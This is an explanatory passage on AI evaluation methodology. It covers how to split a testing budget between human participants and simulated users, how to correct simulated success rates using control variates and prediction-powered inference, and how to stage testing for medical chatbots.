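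Testers can also check a simulator with systems whose quality they already know. For *ConvApparel*, Meshi, Balog and colleagues collected conversations between people and clothing recommenders, some good and some deliberately bad, and recorded how satisfied the people were. A tester can run a simulated user with both kinds and see whether its satisfaction drops with the bad ones, as people's did.

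## How should a fixed budget be split between people and simulators?

Checks on a simulator's realism don't reliably show how far a dialogue system's success rate with the simulator is from its rate with people. A tester who needs the rate with people therefore has to pay for some human sessions, and the first step is to work out how many it takes to estimate that rate more accurately than the simulator does.

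### Bias against noise

Extra simulated conversations don't remove a simulator's bias b, the shift discussed earlier, so the squared error never falls below b². With m human sessions it is p(1 − p) ÷ m, where p is the success rate with people. The two are equal when

m = p(1 − p) ÷ b².

In the Prolific study, GPT-5.2 succeeded with 63.6% of people. The largest overestimate of this rate among the 31 simulators was 14.2 points. The table shows how many human sessions match a simulator with that bias or a smaller one.

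| Simulator's bias | Human sessions needed to match it |
|---|---|
| 14.2 points | 12 |
| 10 points | 24 |
| 5 points | 93 |
| 2 points | 579 |

Twelve people would measure the success rate about as accurately as a million conversations with the worst of those simulators. Matching the accuracy of a more typical simulator would take more people.

This calculation concerns the absolute success rate of one system, and it assumes that role-playing participants succeed as often as real customers, which may not be true. When two systems are compared, the simulator's biases cancel if they are equal. If two chatbots succeed with 60% and 70% of people, and the simulator's biases for them differ by d, a human test needs 0.45 ÷ d² sessions per chatbot to match the simulator's accuracy. That is 180 sessions if the biases differ by five percentage points and 4,500 if they differ by one. A simulator that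 is too biased to estimate a success rate may therefore still be the best affordable way to compare two versions of the same chatbot.

The tester doesn't know the bias b in advance and needs human sessions to measure it. If simulated runs are plentiful, nearly all the uncertainty in the measured bias comes from the human sample, so measuring the bias to within three points takes about as many human sessions as measuring the success rate directly to the same precision. Simulation saves human sessions only if people and simulated users tend to succeed on the same tasks, or if the tester can reuse the correction.

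### Correcting simulated runs with human ones

Suppose Nora's shop has 200 test tasks, and the chatbot succeeds on 74% of them with simulated users. People do a random 40 of the same tasks. On those 40, the chatbot succeeds on 60% with people and 70% with simulated users. The 40 tasks were evidently a little harder than the rest, so 60% is probably too low an estimate of its success with people on all 200. Adding the gap between people and simulated users on the shared tasks (−10 points) to the overall simulated rate gives an estimate of 64%.

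In general, the combined estimate is

(human rate on shared tasks) + λ × (simulated rate on all tasks − simulated rate on shared tasks),

where λ sets how much weight the simulator gets. With λ = 1 this is the calculation above, and with λ = 0 it is the human result alone. Let σ² be the variance of human outcomes, σₛ² that of simulated ones, and ρ the correlation between the two on the same task. With m human sessions and N simulated ones, including those on the shared tasks, the variance of the estimate is

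σ² ÷ m − (2λρσσₛ − λ²σₛ²) × (1 ÷ m − 1 ÷ N).

The second term is the saving. It is largest at λ = ρσ ÷ σₛ, which leaves

σ² × [(1 − ρ²) ÷ m + ρ² ÷ N].

The simulator's bias cancels because it affects the simulated rate equally on all tasks and on the shared tasks. The benefit of using the simulator therefore depends on ρ. If σ and σₛ are equal, plain subtraction (λ = 1) is better than ignoring the simulator when ρ is above 0.5 and worse when it is below.

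Statisticians call this a control variate. Chaganty, Mussmann and Liang (2018) applied it to automatic scores for summaries and answers to questions in *The price of debiasing automatic metrics in natural language evaluation*. They proved that no other unbiased estimate using the same score has a lower worst-case variance. If the automatic score is free, it needs a correlation of about 0.71 with human judgements to halve the number of judgements required. In practice the method saved only 7% to 13%, partly because the scores correlated poorly with human judgements (0.31 for one question-answering system). People also disagreed with one another, so even a perfect automatic score would have cut the number of judgements only to about a third.

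In 2023 Angelopoulos and colleagues extended the idea to many other statistics under the name prediction-powered inference, the subject of *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026). Broska, Howes and van Loon adapted it in 2025 to studies that mix human participants with language models playing participants. *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results* (2026) uses it to examine whether simulated participants can improve an experiment's estimates even when their answers are biased. *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (2025) reports that a small set of human answers cut the bias of simulated survey respondents to below 5%. It also finds that, of 1,000 human answers, 60% to 80% should go to correcting the simulator and the rest to training it. The same answers can't be used for both, because a simulator will look too accurate on data it was trained on.

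These studies correct survey and experimental answers, where a single reply determines the outcome. In a conversation, chance can affect the outcome at more points, which matters for ρ.

### When does combining pay?

Simulated sessions are cheap but not free. Let r be the square root of the cost of a simulated session divided by the cost of a human one. If the tester splits the budget in the best way, the standard error of the combined estimate is

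√(1 − ρ²) + ρr

times what the same money would achieve with people alone. Combining therefore pays only if this is below 1, which means

ρ > 2r ÷ (1 + r²).

When people cost ten times as much as simulated users, ρ has to exceed about 0.57. At a hundred times, 0.20 is enough.

Suppose the budget is $1,500, a human session costs $5 and a simulated one costs 5 cents. Both prices include running the tested system, and they are round numbers in line with the prices given earlier. Spending the whole budget on human sessions would buy 300 of them.

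| Correlation ρ | Human sessions | Simulated sessions | Standard error | Equivalent number of human sessions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People alone | 300 | 0 | 2.8 points | 300 |
| 0.5 | 284 | 1,638 | 2.5 points | 358 |
| 0.7 | 273 | 2,678 | 2.2 points | 488 |

Even at ρ = 0.7, 91% of the budget goes to people, because simulated sessions are so cheap that the remaining 9% buys as many as are useful. The formula also assumes a new task for each simulated session, but τ-bench has only 165 tasks, so in practice the extra sessions would repeat them.

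The best ratio of human to simulated sessions is r × √(1 − ρ²) ÷ ρ, so it changes with the square root of the price ratio. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) derives a similar rule for grading. Its cheap grader cost about a sixteenth as much as GPT-5, which stood in for the best available judgement, and under the rule GPT-5 should have labelled about 17% of the cases. The experiment used GPT-5 for 5%, yet ranked systems with 94% accuracy at a fourteenth of the cost of using it for every case. Evidently, a somewhat wrong split can still be good enough for ranking systems.

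Two refinements help testers with more complicated choices. *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation* (2025) gives a method for deciding case by case whether an expensive rating is worth buying. *Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) divides the budget among several sources at different prices, shifting from cheap sources to accurate ones as the budget grows.

### How high is ρ in practice?

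Kantharuban and Mueller report how often human and simulated conversations on the same τ-bench task had the same outcome, and ρ follows roughly from their figures. People succeeded 61% of the time, and GPT-5.4 Mini, with the standard prompt, 70%. The published agreement score of 0.56 implies that both succeeded on about 45.6% of pairs. Unrelated outcomes would give 0.61 × 0.70 = 42.7%, so

ρ ≈ (0.456 − 0.427) ÷ √(0.61 × 0.39 × 0.70 × 0.30) ≈ 0.13.

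The same calculation gives a correlation of 0.17 for Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite and 0.05 for Llama 3.1 8B. All three are below the 0.20 needed at a hundredfold price difference. Even if simulation were free and unlimited, a correlation of 0.17 would save only 3% of the human sessions.

The paper's own method, CUE, reaches about 0.26 with Gemini, but a tester couldn't use that figure here because CUE's replays need a matching human conversation, which exists only for the shared tasks. Simulated users on the other tasks would come from a different process, which would make the correction invalid.

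A better simulator would help only up to a point, because people don't agree with one another either. In 12 of the 34 pairs (35.3%) of *SimulatorArena* workers who shared a maths problem and a tutor, one worker reached the correct answer and the other didn't. Unrelated outcomes would have differed in about 45% of pairs, so the correlation between two people is only about 0.2. A single run of a simulated student who behaved exactly like another person would match a worker's outcome no better than that. Averaging many runs of that perfect simulator for each problem would raise ρ to √0.2, or about 0.45, and save a fifth of the human sessions. This estimate is very rough because it rests on 34 pairs, and the ceiling would be higher on a benchmark where some tasks nearly always succeed and others nearly always fail.

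Ratings look slightly more promising. In *SimulatorArena*, the simulators' correlation with people's ratings of single conversations ranged from 0.24 to 0.38, which would save 6% to 15%. The saving would be smaller for a single assistant, because part of each correlation comes from differences in quality between assistants.

The best figures come from Chang and colleagues, whose fine-tuned simulator produced results that correlated with people's at 0.63 and 0.65 on questions it hadn't trained on. They compared averages over at least five people per question, so the correlation with a single person's answer would be lower. The chatbots' scores with no user at all correlated with people's results at 0.49 and 0.61, compared with 0.41 and 0.39 for the simulator before fine-tuning. The scores combined with human results therefore don't have to come from a simulated user, and for quiz-like tasks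 a plain automatic test may be both cheaper and better than a simulator that hasn't been fine-tuned.

*Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) points out that a model's ratings can be useful without agreeing closely with people's, and the formula supports this when the model's output is free. A developer who has already run thousands of simulated conversations loses almost nothing by using them to adjust the human result. But on present evidence it makes little sense to buy simulated conversations just to estimate a single success rate more precisely, so the $1,500 should be spent on people.

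### Using one correction many times

Simulators make more sense when the same human data serves a series of tests. Suppose the shop spends its $1,500 on 300 human sessions with version 1 of its chatbot and finds that simulated users overstate success by eight points. It then tests each later version with 1,000 simulated conversations, for $50, and subtracts the eight points. If the bias typically drifts by two points between versions, the error in each new estimate is about

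√(2.8² + 1.5² + 2²) ≈ 3.7 points,

where 2.8 comes from the original human sample and 1.5 from the simulated one. A fresh human test of that quality would cost around $850 each time. If the bias drifts by ten points, the correction is worthless, and the shop can't tell which case it is in without going back to people.

The closest evidence on whether such corrections carry over comes from surveys. In *Wrong Together*, Zerhoudi (2026) had six language models answer 60 opinion questions as people from 12 countries, and compared the results with real surveys. Zerhoudi then estimated the models' average error on each answer in seven countries and subtracted it from their predictions for the other five. The typical error fell from 19.4 points to 12.9. Subtracting corrections that belonged to other questions raised it to 24.6, so the gain depended on matching each correction to its question. Error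 fell by 12.3 points for the third of questions whose errors varied least between countries, but by only 1.9 points for the third whose errors varied most.

A simulator's bias may well change when a new version of the chatbot asks different questions. Earlier sections gave examples of simulators whose errors differed a lot between systems. Reusing a correction from the previous version is reasonable after a small change to the chatbot, but risky after a change of the underlying model.

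Agreement between several simulators can't reveal an error they share. *Wrong Together* found that 58% of the variance in its six models' errors was common to all of them. About two thirds of that common part was the same in every country, so it cancelled out when Zerhoudi compared two countries. Disagreement between the models was therefore a better warning sign for comparisons than for single figures. A wrong comparison showed more disagreement than a right one 87% of the time, against 71% for single figures.

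Sending the fifth of comparisons with the most disagreement to people helped only somewhat. Among the remaining comparisons that the data could settle, the share that was wrong by more than ten points fell from 63.7% to 54.8%. Disagreement is therefore a sensible way to decide what people should check first, but low disagreement is not a reason to trust the remaining comparisons.

### A staged procedure

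The calculations suggest using simulators and people at different stages, and most published advice is similar. During development, simulated users can test every version. *How to Dogfood Your AI Chat Agent* (2026) describes a pipeline that does this. Its simulated users have five types of goal and five styles of pursuing them, and the pipeline uses ten categories of failure and decides automatically whether to release. Simulated conversations suit the early steps of such a pipeline, which check whether a change broke something. An automatic release decision is harder to defend, because a pass mark of, say, 80% with simulated users doesn't correspond to a fixed level of performance with customers.

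*Lost in Simulation* recommends reporting results with several simulators, because its scores moved a lot when only the simulated customer changed. Zhou and colleagues agree that this guards against a quirk of one model or prompt, but say it can't replace a human check when the claim is about real users. They propose comparing agents broadly in simulation, then having people do a smaller set of tasks, both easy and hard, from every domain, and reporting whether the ranking and main conclusions hold. They also recommend using separate human conversations to improve a simulator and to evaluate it.

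Spreading the smaller set of tasks evenly over difficulty levels, as the four-country study did, is a good way to see where simulators go wrong. But that study's 18 tasks were harder on average than the full retail set, so a tester who wants the overall rate has to weight each level by its share of the full set. Sorting tasks by difficulty with one set of runs and comparing people against a separate set avoids the regression to the mean that affected the study.

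It is usually better to add tasks than people per task. If two people's outcomes on the same task correlate at 0.2, then 300 sessions spread over 18 tasks give a tester about as much information about customers' requests in general as 73 sessions on separate tasks would. Spread over 150 tasks, the 300 sessions are equivalent to 250 sessions on separate tasks.

A modest-sized human check can confirm only large differences between chatbots. With 100 human sessions per chatbot, the difference between two success rates has a standard error of nearly seven points. If the better chatbot is truly ten points ahead, it will rank first in about 93% of such checks. With a five-point lead, that falls to about 77%. A report that a ranking held up in a human check should therefore give the number of sessions and the margin.

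Some checks of a simulator don't need new conversations. For *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026), nine members of a university read logged conversations while imagining themselves as the user, to check whether the simulated user had stopped where a person would. Reading is quicker than chatting and shows when a simulator stops too early or too late, but not what a person would have typed instead.

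Kantharuban and Mueller recommend comparing simulators' outcomes directly with people's whenever possible. They also propose replaying old human conversations with newer agents, though they haven't tested whether this preserves the ranking of several agents. *SimulatorArena* is the most optimistic, describing simulators with user profiles as a practical alternative to human evaluation. Its evidence supports using them to tell weak assistants from strong ones, which is much of what developers need early on but only a small part of what they need before a release.

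### Where mistakes can hurt people

For a medical chatbot, the order of spending should change. In a study by Bean and colleagues, simulated patients named a relevant condition about 26 points more often than real participants did. With a bias that large, the formula above implies that four human sessions would have been as informative as any number of simulated ones. Bean and colleagues recommend systematic testing with human users before such systems reach the public.

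A developer can test the chatbot on simulated patients first, to fix obvious dangers such as a wrong emergency number before volunteers use it. Most of the budget can then go to testing with people before anyone decides whether to release it. Participants who act out a scenario, as in the Oxford study, also face much less risk than patients.

Human sessions are a poor way to find rare harms, however. If 300 sessions produce no dangerous answer, the true rate could still be as high as 1%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Ruling out a rate of one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 sessions without a failure, or $15,000 at $5 each. The same number of simulated sessions costs $150. Simulated sessions can't establish how often patients would get dangerous answers, but any dangerous answer they produce is worth fixing. A developer can then have people try the situations in which it appeared.
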